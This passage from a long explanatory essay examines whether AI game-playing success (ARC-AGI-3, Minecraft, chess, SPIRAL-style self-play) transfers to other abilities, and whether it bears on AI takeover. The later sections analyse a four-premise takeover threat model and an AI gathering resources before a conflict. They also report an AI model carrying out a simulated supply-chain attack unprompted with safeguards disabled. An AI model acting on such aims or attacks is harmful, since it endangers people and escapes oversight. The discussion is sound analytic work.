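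The *Standard* harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward any notes a model writes in its replies. According to OpenAI's July article, the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A model might work out what a key does and then lose that reasoning on the next turn, unless it had written the conclusion down.

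The *Provider Adapter* harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Neither feature contains any information about the games.

OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With both features switched on, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize then tested Astra with both harnesses and several amounts of reasoning.

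| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, which is 36 points at the max setting and 45 at high. With the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

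TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score used the Provider Adapter and Sol's used the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

### Which score is the fair one?

The Standard score is better for comparing models, because they all get the same help. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a puzzle game remembers their thoughts from one move to the next.

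Chollet, who helped design ARC-AGI-3, takes a similar view of what a harness may include. The Decoder reports that he accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, if testers report the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. An early experiment, in which researchers built harnesses around a few public games, shows why. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. The harness had supplied a strategy for some games that was useless in others.

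With the Provider Adapter and the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. These results surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

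The result suggests that Astra needs fewer actions than a typical first-time player, but it doesn't show that Astra is superhuman at these games in the strict sense. The baseline is the median among members of the public who completed a level on their first attempt. ARC Prize didn't select them for skill at puzzles, and nobody has measured how well the best puzzle players would do, either on first sight or after practice.

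The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

The other uncertainty is whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. A company could generate thousands of them for training, which would make the test games much more familiar to the model. ARC Prize believes something similar happened, deliberately or not, with its older puzzles. When tested on those, Gemini 3 gave the right colours for the puzzles' number codes, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for because they differ so much from the public ones. But ARC Prize can't inspect OpenAI's training data, and OpenAI could have trained on similar games in the four months between GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% and Astra's 62.7%.

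### What is left of the early 2026 argument

Astra completed nearly all of a set of unpublished games with no instructions and no harness built for them, so "almost certain failure" is no longer true of unfamiliar games in general. NYU Tandon's summary also said that language models lack the means to accumulate and refine knowledge over a long interaction. In ARC-AGI-3, however, Astra accumulated enough knowledge to finish the games without any change to its weights. It wrote compact notes on the rules it had inferred, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans, then used them in later moves.

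The low scores in AI GameStore and Zork are still valid for the models tested, but they don't reliably predict how newer models would perform. AI GameStore would be a useful next test for Astra because its games look and behave much more like commercial games than ARC-AGI-3's do.

The test on the top 100 commercial games remains a challenge. ARC Prize emphasizes that its games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 games also pause until the player acts, and as noted earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on other benchmarks when the game kept running. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still wrote hypothetically about what a truly general gaming agent "would unlock".

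In a demonstration cited in OpenAI's July article, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in the commercial game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is closer to what Togelius and his colleagues asked for than any grid puzzle is. But it was a single successful run of a sequel, and the model had probably read a lot about the first game. A fair test would also count failed runs and compare the model's total playing time with that of people who know the first game.

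### Four agents finish Minecraft

In October 2026, Google DeepMind announced that four agents running on its Gemini 4 Argon model had finished Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore*, a Romanian news report, relays the company's account. The agents started in a randomly generated world with nothing prepared. They divided the work by sending each other text messages, and people monitored them only for safety.

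The agents acted mostly by writing code. They produced 2,783 programs in 27 hours, about one every two or three minutes per agent, and had to fix many of them after errors. To reach the dragon, they had to gather materials, make equipment, visit other dimensions and find an underground fortress. DeepMind avoided several shortcuts from earlier community attempts, such as switching off the monsters or starting with an explored map. After destroying the last crystal healing the dragon, the agents needed another 39 minutes to kill it, and the agent that struck the final blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

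This is impressive evidence of long-term planning and recovery from mistakes, but Minecraft was already familiar to the model. The internet has many guides to the game, and Argon also did well in the other Minecraft test described earlier, without extra game training. Somebody who had never heard of Minecraft would have to discover the crafting recipes, the other dimensions and the way to the dragon, most of which Argon probably knew before it started.

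Prior knowledge of a game can save a lot of learning time. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system, started Minecraft without any. Scientific American reports that it took about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, even with rewards for intermediate steps. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes, and finding a diamond is a much earlier step than defeating the dragon. The comparison isn't exact, because Dreamer also had to learn the controls.

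Writing programs also avoids much of what makes video games hard for a model. A program can run at the speed of the game while the model thinks about what to do next. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius called playing in real time from the screen alone, as SIMA 2 does, "hard mode".

DeepMind could separate the agents' prior knowledge from what they discovered during play by repeating the run in an altered Minecraft with new names, new recipes and a different route to the end. Several runs would be better than one, because a single success isn't enough to estimate how often the agents would fail.

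### General models at chess

Astra and Argon can handle a wide range of tasks, but that doesn't imply they play games as well as AlphaZero or Stockfish. Chess is a good game for comparing general models with specialized engines, because chess engines are far stronger than any person and general models are trained on a lot of text about chess.

The evidence from 2025 models points to a large gap, since both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 made errors about legal moves in the chess tests described earlier. Even a small error rate is costly over a whole game. A player with a 1% chance of an illegal move on each turn would get through 40 moves without one only 67% of the time:

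0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

If an illegal move loses the game, this player forfeits a third of its games, however well it plays otherwise. Stockfish checks legality with ordinary code, so it never makes illegal moves.

Kaggle's Game Arena, a Google platform, has general models play chess against each other. The top-ranked model is better at chess than its rivals, but all of them could be much weaker than a chess engine. To measure the gap, testers should match each model against versions of Stockfish with known ratings, and report the thinking time and the number of forfeits. ARC-AGI-3 and Minecraft scores can't substitute for these matches, because neither measures how well a model plays against a strong opponent.

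The result would also depend on what the model is allowed to use. A model that can run code could download Stockfish and copy its moves, which would not measure the model's own chess skill. It could also build its own engine, and there is some evidence that current models can do this for simpler games. Clauday's *Frontier Coding Agents Now Implement AlphaZero in Three Hours* summarizes an experiment by Joshua Sherwood, Ben Aybar and Benjamin Kaplan, who gave coding agents three hours on consumer hardware to build an AlphaZero-style player for Connect Four. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 built a player in each of eight trials, and seven of those players beat a perfect program when moving first. None of the three other agents built more than two players that did so.

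Connect Four is a won game for the first player, so these players only had to avoid giving the win away, rather than outwit a perfect opponent. That is still an achievement for three hours of work. The new network has the skill at Connect Four, though, while Opus 4.7 contributed the ability to write and run the training program. This is method reuse again, except that the general model now does work that DeepMind's researchers once did by hand. If a game has a good simulator, a model might produce a very strong player this way even if it plays badly itself. Chess would take far more computing than Connect Four, and without a simulator the new network would have nothing to practise on.

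### From breadth to games, not from games to breadth

AlphaZero raised the question of whether a system that masters games gains abilities elsewhere. The evidence from Astra and Argon concerns the opposite direction, because their developers began with broad training and the models turned out to be competent at games. This could happen even if practice at games contributed nothing to their other abilities, so Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is no reason to expect a better chess engine to be better at anything else.

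Togelius and his colleagues describe programming as a kind of game, with clear rules, a definite goal and quick feedback from tests, and they argue that models are good at it because they have trained on it so extensively. If they are right, some of the broad training behind today's models already resembles game practice. That training may have taught models to explore, test guesses and keep track of a plan, or those abilities may come mostly from text. We can't tell which from a finished model's scores. An experiment would have to train only one of two identical copies of a model on games, then compare how both perform on other tasks.

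## Whether training on games improves performance outside games

AlphaZero's learning method can solve some problems that aren't games, but each application is trained separately, so this doesn't show that playing a game makes a system better at other work.

### Turning a problem into a game

To apply AlphaZero's method to a new problem, researchers have to define the possible situations, the moves, and a score that a program can calculate. DeepMind did this for matrix multiplication with AlphaTensor in 2022, for short computer programs with AlphaDev in 2023, and for mathematical proofs with AlphaProof in 2024.

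A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they run a neural network. The ordinary way to multiply two small ones takes eight multiplications:

```
| a  b |     | e  f |     | ae + bg    af + bh |
| c  d |  ×  | g  h |  =  | ce + dg    cf + dh |
```

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

```
m1 = (a + d)(e + h)      m5 = (a + b)h
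m2 = (c + d)e            m6 = (c − a)(e + f)
m3 = a(f − h)            m7 = (b − d)(g + h)
m4 = d(g − e)

top left    = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7      top right    = m3 + m5
bottom left = m2 + m4                bottom right = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
```

The extra additions matter little because each letter can also stand for a block of a larger matrix, and multiplying blocks takes far more work than adding them. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, Strassen's method applied at every level needs only about 26% as many multiplications as the standard method.

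AlphaTensor treats the search for such a list as a single-player game. The position records what is still missing from the four sums. A move consists of adding one multiplication to the list and choosing which sums to add it to or subtract it from. The game ends when nothing is missing, and the player loses a point for each move, so the shortest list gets the best score.

The top right entry of the product is af + bh. Strassen's algorithm gets it by adding m3, which is af − ah, and m5, which is ah + bh. The first move introduces an ah term that doesn't belong in the answer, and the second cancels it. A player has to make moves like the first, which help only later, so a value function and search are useful here.

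| System | Situation | Move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | What the sums still need | One multiplication | Fewer multiplications |
| AlphaDev | The program so far and the contents of memory | One processor instruction | Correct output and speed |
| AlphaProof | The statements left to prove | One step in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check | A complete, valid proof |

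AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. AlphaDev found faster routines for sorting a few items, which became part of a widely used C++ library. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached the silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

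DeepMind trained each system for its own kind of problem, and none started from a network that had learned chess or Go. AlphaTensor's network trained on several matrix sizes at once, and training on one size helped with others, but this is transfer within a single family of problems. AlphaProof started from a language model, then trained on millions of mathematical statements. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it also trained on variations of each problem. These successes are evidence that the training method works wherever a program can check the answer exactly.

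### SPIRAL, from simple games to mathematics

Researchers can use language models to test whether training on a game improves other skills, because the same model can play a game and answer mathematics questions. In the experiments described earlier, skill transferred between similar text games, but mathematics differs much more from these games.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (*SPIRAL*, 2025) trained small language models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and a game in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training included no mathematics problems.

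Some roles are easier to win than others, so SPIRAL compares each result with the usual one:

advantage = result − average result for this role in this game

Training subtracts a player's average score from each result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

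The researchers tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won. The table gives the average scores.

| Starting model | Untrained on games | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
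| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains weren't a lucky run. Three repetitions with the smallest model averaged 44.5, plus or minus half a point, and doubling the imitation data didn't close the gap. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the improvement, with an average of 43.4.

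Only *base* models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had much training in answering questions, made big gains. The two models in the table with such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points, and an instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B gained 1.8. This suggests that much of the improvement came from learning to use existing knowledge properly.

Results in the games support the same conclusion. Before SPIRAL training, the Qwen3-4B base model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games, while random moves won 24.5%. In a dice game that wasn't in the training set, the base model won 0.2% of games. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6%, but so did the ordinary instruction-trained version, which had no SPIRAL training. The base model probably lost mainly because it couldn't reliably produce a valid move.

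Liu and colleagues also compared self-play on games with direct training on mathematics. Mathematics training raised the 4B model's average by 12.0 points, and game training raised it by 10.5. Training on mathematics first and then games raised it by 13.9, far less than the sum of the two. A model this small may not be able to improve much further, but the small combined gain also suggests that both kinds of training mostly brought out the same abilities.

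### What fixed opponents show

One control kept the same game but changed the opponent. After training on Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the 4B model averaged 33.4 on the eight tests, slightly below its starting point. After training against a Mistral model, it averaged 29.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on an opponent that improves along with the player, not merely on learning how the game works.

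This control has a flaw. The model won none of its games against Gemini early in training, so it had little success to learn from, and it ended up worse than the untrained model on four of the six mathematics tests. We therefore can't use this run to estimate how much a harmless but uninformative run would have achieved.

Outside mathematics, the same run produced most of the gain seen with self-play. On MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, the score rose from 47.2 to 55.5, compared with 57.7 after self-play. On the science test it rose from 30.6 to 35.3, compared with 37.0. The untrained model had worked examples in its prompt for both tests, but the trained models did not, so part of the gains may come from the change of prompt.

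### Which habits of reasoning carried over

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. They found three common patterns.

| Pattern | Share of games late in training | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases separately | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
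| Noticing a pattern | 35% | 45% |

A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can use case analysis and expected value together. Folding loses one chip, while calling loses two because the jack can't win, so the player should fold. Case analysis also helps with an equation that has an unknown whole number n, where a solver can try n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. Expected value is less useful in mathematics because most problems don't involve a gamble, which is how Liu and colleagues explain its lower rate of transfer.

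Their explanation is sensible, and 28% isn't necessarily a failure of transfer, because a model shouldn't calculate expected values in 78% of algebra problems. The similarity between 72% and 71% doesn't show that the model learned case-by-case analysis from the games either, because language models have read plenty of mathematics that proceeds that way. Labels from before and after training, along with labels from a control model, would be better evidence.

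### STRATAGEM and the choice of games

A win in SPIRAL earns the same reward whether the model reasoned carefully or relied on a rule such as "a king usually wins, so bet". Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to reward the reasoning that was more likely to be useful elsewhere. They used the same three games and changed the advantage to

new advantage = φ × game advantage + 0.2 × ψ

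GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and assigned both scores. φ runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the reasoning uses general concepts and a clear structure. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the reasoning deepens and adapts as a game goes on. A win with an advantage of 0.6 counts as 0.7 if φ is 1 and ψ is 0.5, but as 0 if both scores are 0. A loss with φ at 0 also counts as 0, so the model learns more from games with abstract reasoning, whether it won or lost them.

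The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and also reran SPIRAL with its published code.

| Test | Untrained | SPIRAL, rerun | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
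| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

STRATAGEM did better than the rerun of SPIRAL on eight of the nine tests. On the eight tests that both papers used, however, SPIRAL's average gain fell from 10.5 points in the original paper to 4.4 in the rerun, and STRATAGEM's average score of 43.3 is slightly below the 44.5 that SPIRAL's developers had reported. The two teams used different hardware and evaluation settings, which may explain the difference, but a result that varies this much between laboratories needs more replication.

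Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so doubling the 2024 score from 10% to 20% means solving six problems instead of three.

Training on all three games gave a better average than training on any one of them.

| Training | Average over the nine tests | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 44.9 | 13.3 | 38.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 45.9 | 13.3 | 41.2 |
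| Negotiation | 44.6 | 10.0 | 42.3 |
| All three | 47.2 | 20.0 | 41.5 |

Feng and colleagues argue that a mix of games combines different reasoning skills. That may be right, but more than half of the mix's advantage over poker alone comes from solving two more AIME problems. It's also unclear how much of STRATAGEM's improvement comes from the games, because its training also relied on another model, GPT-4, to judge the reasoning. Using the same GPT-4 scoring on an ordinary writing task would help separate the effect of the games from the effect of the scoring.

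### When random rewards also work

Research on mathematics training gives the strongest reason for caution. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that a model could improve at mathematics even when its rewards were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

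If coin tosses can raise a model's mathematics score, a higher score after training on games doesn't prove that the model learned anything from winning. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

One explanation involves *clipping*, a limit on how much a single update can raise or lower the probability of an output. With a limit of 20%, an output with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. An output at 0.90 could rise to 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts its increase. Updates from random rewards can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen models, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often helps them in mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are and supply no useful information.

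Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data, and only correct rewards steadily improved performance on them. The base models also did much worse with the standard chat format than without it, so some of the apparent learning was getting used to the format.

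Memorization may be only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on meaningless strings of text, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply, although the rewards contained no information in either case. The paper proposes that a prompt can call up abilities the model already has, which random updates can then make easier to use. *Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open.

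The objection applies only partly to SPIRAL. Octothinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, gained 8.0 points, so the gains weren't confined to Qwen. Qwen3-4B also improved from 6.2 to 13.3 on AIME 2025, a contest on which the random-reward gains largely disappeared. But Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, and the newer Qwen3 models may not have had the same exposure to each test.

### When the gain is in the format

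A model can also score higher by writing the same answers where the scoring program looks for them. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained on mathematics and then tested on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Many scoring programs look for the answer in a special box. Before the mathematics training, the models often gave the right answer in an ordinary sentence, and the programs marked it wrong.

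On one science test, scoring with such a program gave a gain of 30.6 points. The gain fell to 9.8 points when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also detected answers in the text. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, rescoring removed 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests. It removed almost none of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe.

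SPIRAL and STRATAGEM both trained base models on games and then tested them on multiple-choice questions. STRATAGEM prompted the models to put their final move in a box during play and their final answer in a box during the tests. Some of the gains outside mathematics could therefore come from learning the answer format, and rescoring the stored answers without regard to format would show how many.

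### Chess lessons and active control groups

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked whether chess makes children better at school. Strong chess players tend to do well at other mental tasks, but people who are already good at such tasks may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Researchers therefore need to teach chess to some children and compare them with others.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 24 studies of chess lessons for children. Children who had the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on academic and cognitive tests, a worthwhile effect if chess caused it. But most of the studies had only a *passive* control group, which carried on with normal lessons. Children in a new programme may improve because they get more attention or feel more motivated. An *active* control group does a different new activity,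 so it gets those benefits too.

In 2017 Sala and Gobet reported two experiments on learning chess. In the larger one, with 233 children, one group learned chess for 25 hours, another played draughts, and a third did neither. The groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving afterwards, and neither did those in the smaller experiment, which used Go in place of draughts. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and several colleagues reviewed meta-analyses covering chess, music, video games and memory training. Once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average benefit for skills unlike those trained was about zero.

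We can't infer from these results what a language model can learn from poker, because a model plays tens of thousands of games and training changes all its weights. But the lesson about experimental design applies directly, because a language model with no game training is a passive control. It hasn't had the hundreds of updates, the practice at writing out its reasoning, or the training in answer format that come with training on any game.

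### The controls that would settle the matter

The main test would repeat the same self-play training but decide each winner with a coin toss. With nothing else changed, any extra gain from ordinary self-play would have to come from the real results of the games. SPIRAL's random opponent isn't equivalent, because a model still earns more reward against it by playing well.

| Control | What it would separate out | Who has run it |
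|---|---|---|
| Random results in the same game | Benefits that don't depend on playing well | Xie and colleagues, for Snake, as described below |
| Reward for correct format only | Learning to lay out an answer | None of the game studies here |
| A second way of reading the answers | Correct answers that the scorer missed | Lyu, for models trained on mathematics |
| Newly generated problems | Memorized tests | Wu and colleagues, for models trained on mathematics |
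| Equal training on another task | Benefits of any further training | SPIRAL's developers, with mathematics as the other task |

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the coin-toss test. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, to choose the best and worst next moves in the video game Snake, and another copy with random moves marked as correct.

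| Test | Untrained | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 55.4 | 82.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 47.5 | 49.4 |

This is the best evidence that a model can learn something from a game that helps outside it. Training with random labels helped little, so familiarity with the format or extra training alone doesn't explain the large gains. But those gains were in tasks about objects and space, and mathematics improved by only 1.7 points. The Snake prompts also included mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as how to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without this advice, mathematics improved by 0.3 points.

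The training method also mattered. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the same Snake data by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, its mathematics score fell from 47.7 to 38.0. SIMA 2 also scored lower in mathematics after game training.

Running the coin-toss test on SPIRAL would require fairly little compute, since one training run of its 4-billion-parameter model takes about 25 hours on eight graphics processors. Ideally, the test would include both a Llama and a Qwen model and use newly written problems.

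## From winning games to dominance in the real world

Improving at geometry after practicing Snake falls far short of being able to defeat humanity. Still, people who argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity often cite chess engines, because chess is a familiar example of a contest that humans can no longer hope to win.

### The argument from chess

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if you play chess against Garry Kasparov, you can predict that he will win even though you can't predict his moves. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as he does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to AI, using Stockfish as their example of a stronger player. They claim to know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but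 not how it would do so.

In chess, this kind of prediction rests on measurement. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3,700, while the human record is 2,882. The usual formula turns that gap into an expected score for the human:

1 / (1 + 10^(818/400)) ≈ 0.9%

Engine and human ratings come from different pools of players, so the figure is approximate, but nobody doubts the result. For a conflict between an AI and humanity there are no past games to rate, so the argument needs other support. It can be set out as four premises:

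1. Some AI will have aims that conflict with humanity's, and will act on them.
2. That AI will be far more skilled than humanity at whatever decides the conflict, such as planning, science, hacking and persuasion. **This premise needs skill to extend across domains.**
3. Skill will matter more in the conflict than luck or the resources each side has at the start.
4. In a contest of that kind, the far more skilled side nearly always wins, even if its opponent can't see how.

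Chess is excellent evidence for the fourth premise but almost none for the second, because Stockfish can't negotiate or write a computer program, however well it plays. Rather than inferring breadth from chess, Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds people at almost every kind of prediction and planning where there is room to do so. That definition makes the analogy consistent, but we can't determine from chess whether anyone will build such a system.

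An AI might win a fight for control while remaining worse than people in some fields, which would make the breadth premise easier to satisfy. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* points out a similar case in chess, where people still understand some positions better than Stockfish does but lose to it anyway. However, a weakness is harmless only if the opponent can't exploit it, and the attacks on KataGo succeeded by steering games towards a weakness in its play.

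Resources matter in chess too. The engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down, but even an average player can beat an engine that has only a king and a few pawns. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* accepts that AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters working together, but concludes that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Humanity would begin a conflict with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. But a chess game starts at a fixed time with fixed pieces, while an AI could cooperate for years and gather resources before any conflict began. Nobody knows how much skill it would take to offset humanity's advantage.

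### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

The breadth premise had also been at issue in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson doubted this would happen because he expected AI to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies.

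AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, surpassed the best human Go players in 2017 after three days of self-play, without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence against the view that AI progress has to be slow and specific to each domain. He argued that centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary, and that a single laboratory had surpassed human play with one fairly simple network. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI.

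Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. AlphaGo Zero added one more, he argued, but most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. In his view, the best evidence would be how much complexity strong, broad systems turned out to have, and one capable Go program couldn't settle that.

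Large language models have since provided some of that evidence, and it favours Yudkowsky on simplicity. One basic design, trained on a great deal of text, can translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used an off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing and beat more specialized algorithms without even being fine-tuned.

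Hanson was right that accumulated human knowledge would matter. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games because it could generate better ones from the rules of Go, whereas language models get much of their breadth from what people have written. But a model can absorb that writing in a single training run, so the need for human knowledge has slowed AI less than Hanson's position suggested. His doubt that a single system would overtake the world has held up so far, since several companies have produced leading models within months of one another.

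AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that a simple method could replace handwritten Go knowledge. It was weaker evidence about how fast AI would progress in other domains, because its three days of training included about 4.9 million games, which is possible only with a fast simulator.

### What games supply and the world often doesn't

Five things made this kind of training possible: a simulator, fixed rules, a clear score, a closed list of legal moves, and easy repetition, which lets a player lose a million times and start again from the same position. Real-world tasks vary a lot in how many of these they have.

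| | Writing code | Attacking a simulated network | Winning a political conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, the language and the computer | Yes, within the test | No, the players can change them |
| Fast simulator | Yes, by running the program | Yes, the test network | None that reliably predicts how people will react |
| Clear score | Partly, through automatic tests | Yes, the attack reaches its target or doesn't | Rarely, and often only after years |
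| Closed list of moves | No, but a computer can check each attempt | No, but the software accepts only certain commands | No |
| Cheap repetition | Yes | Yes | No, each attempt changes the situation |

Programming is close to a game because a system can write a function, run the tests, see which ones fail and try again thousands of times. But the tests don't show whether the program is useful. Similarly, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that an AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. We should therefore expect AI to become superhuman at passing tests before it becomes superhuman at deciding what software to build.

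Network attacks have a clearer measure of success. TNW reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Without being asked, the model completed a simulated attack through a target's software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a real network, defenders may notice a failed attempt and respond, but attackers can often copy the software and practise on the copy.

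Political conflict has almost none of these features. A country that holds a national election every four years produces 25 results in a century, and the voters, issues and candidates change each time. AlphaZero played tens of millions of chess games under one set of rules. Governments can also postpone the contest, bring in a second player or cut the power, which a chess opponent can't do, and they often do so in response to an opponent who seems to be winning.

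Some parts of politics allow practice. An AI system that talks with millions of people could learn which arguments change their minds, with far more repetition than any politician gets. Measuring success would still be difficult, because what someone says at the end of a conversation isn't the same as how they vote or whom they support in a crisis.

### Cicero and winning with other people's help

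An AI in a political conflict would need human allies, because nobody conquers a country alone. Diplomacy is a good game for studying how an AI might win them. Seven players each control a great power in Europe before the First World War and try to capture supply centres. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, and they can break their promises. Units are equally strong, so a player usually needs a neighbour's support to make progress.

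Self-play isn't enough in games with more than two players, partly because an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees that a program won't lose on average. Copies of a program playing each other could also settle on conventions that human players don't share. A program that expects support that no human would offer will lose, however well it plays against itself.

Meta's researchers described their solution, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). Each turn, it worked roughly as follows:

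1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It planned its own orders in light of those predictions.
3. A language model wrote messages based on the orders Cicero planned and the ones it hoped the other player would give.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would harm its position.

The planning balanced two aims, doing well and behaving as people do. If we hold the other players' expected orders fixed, the chosen policy has this form:

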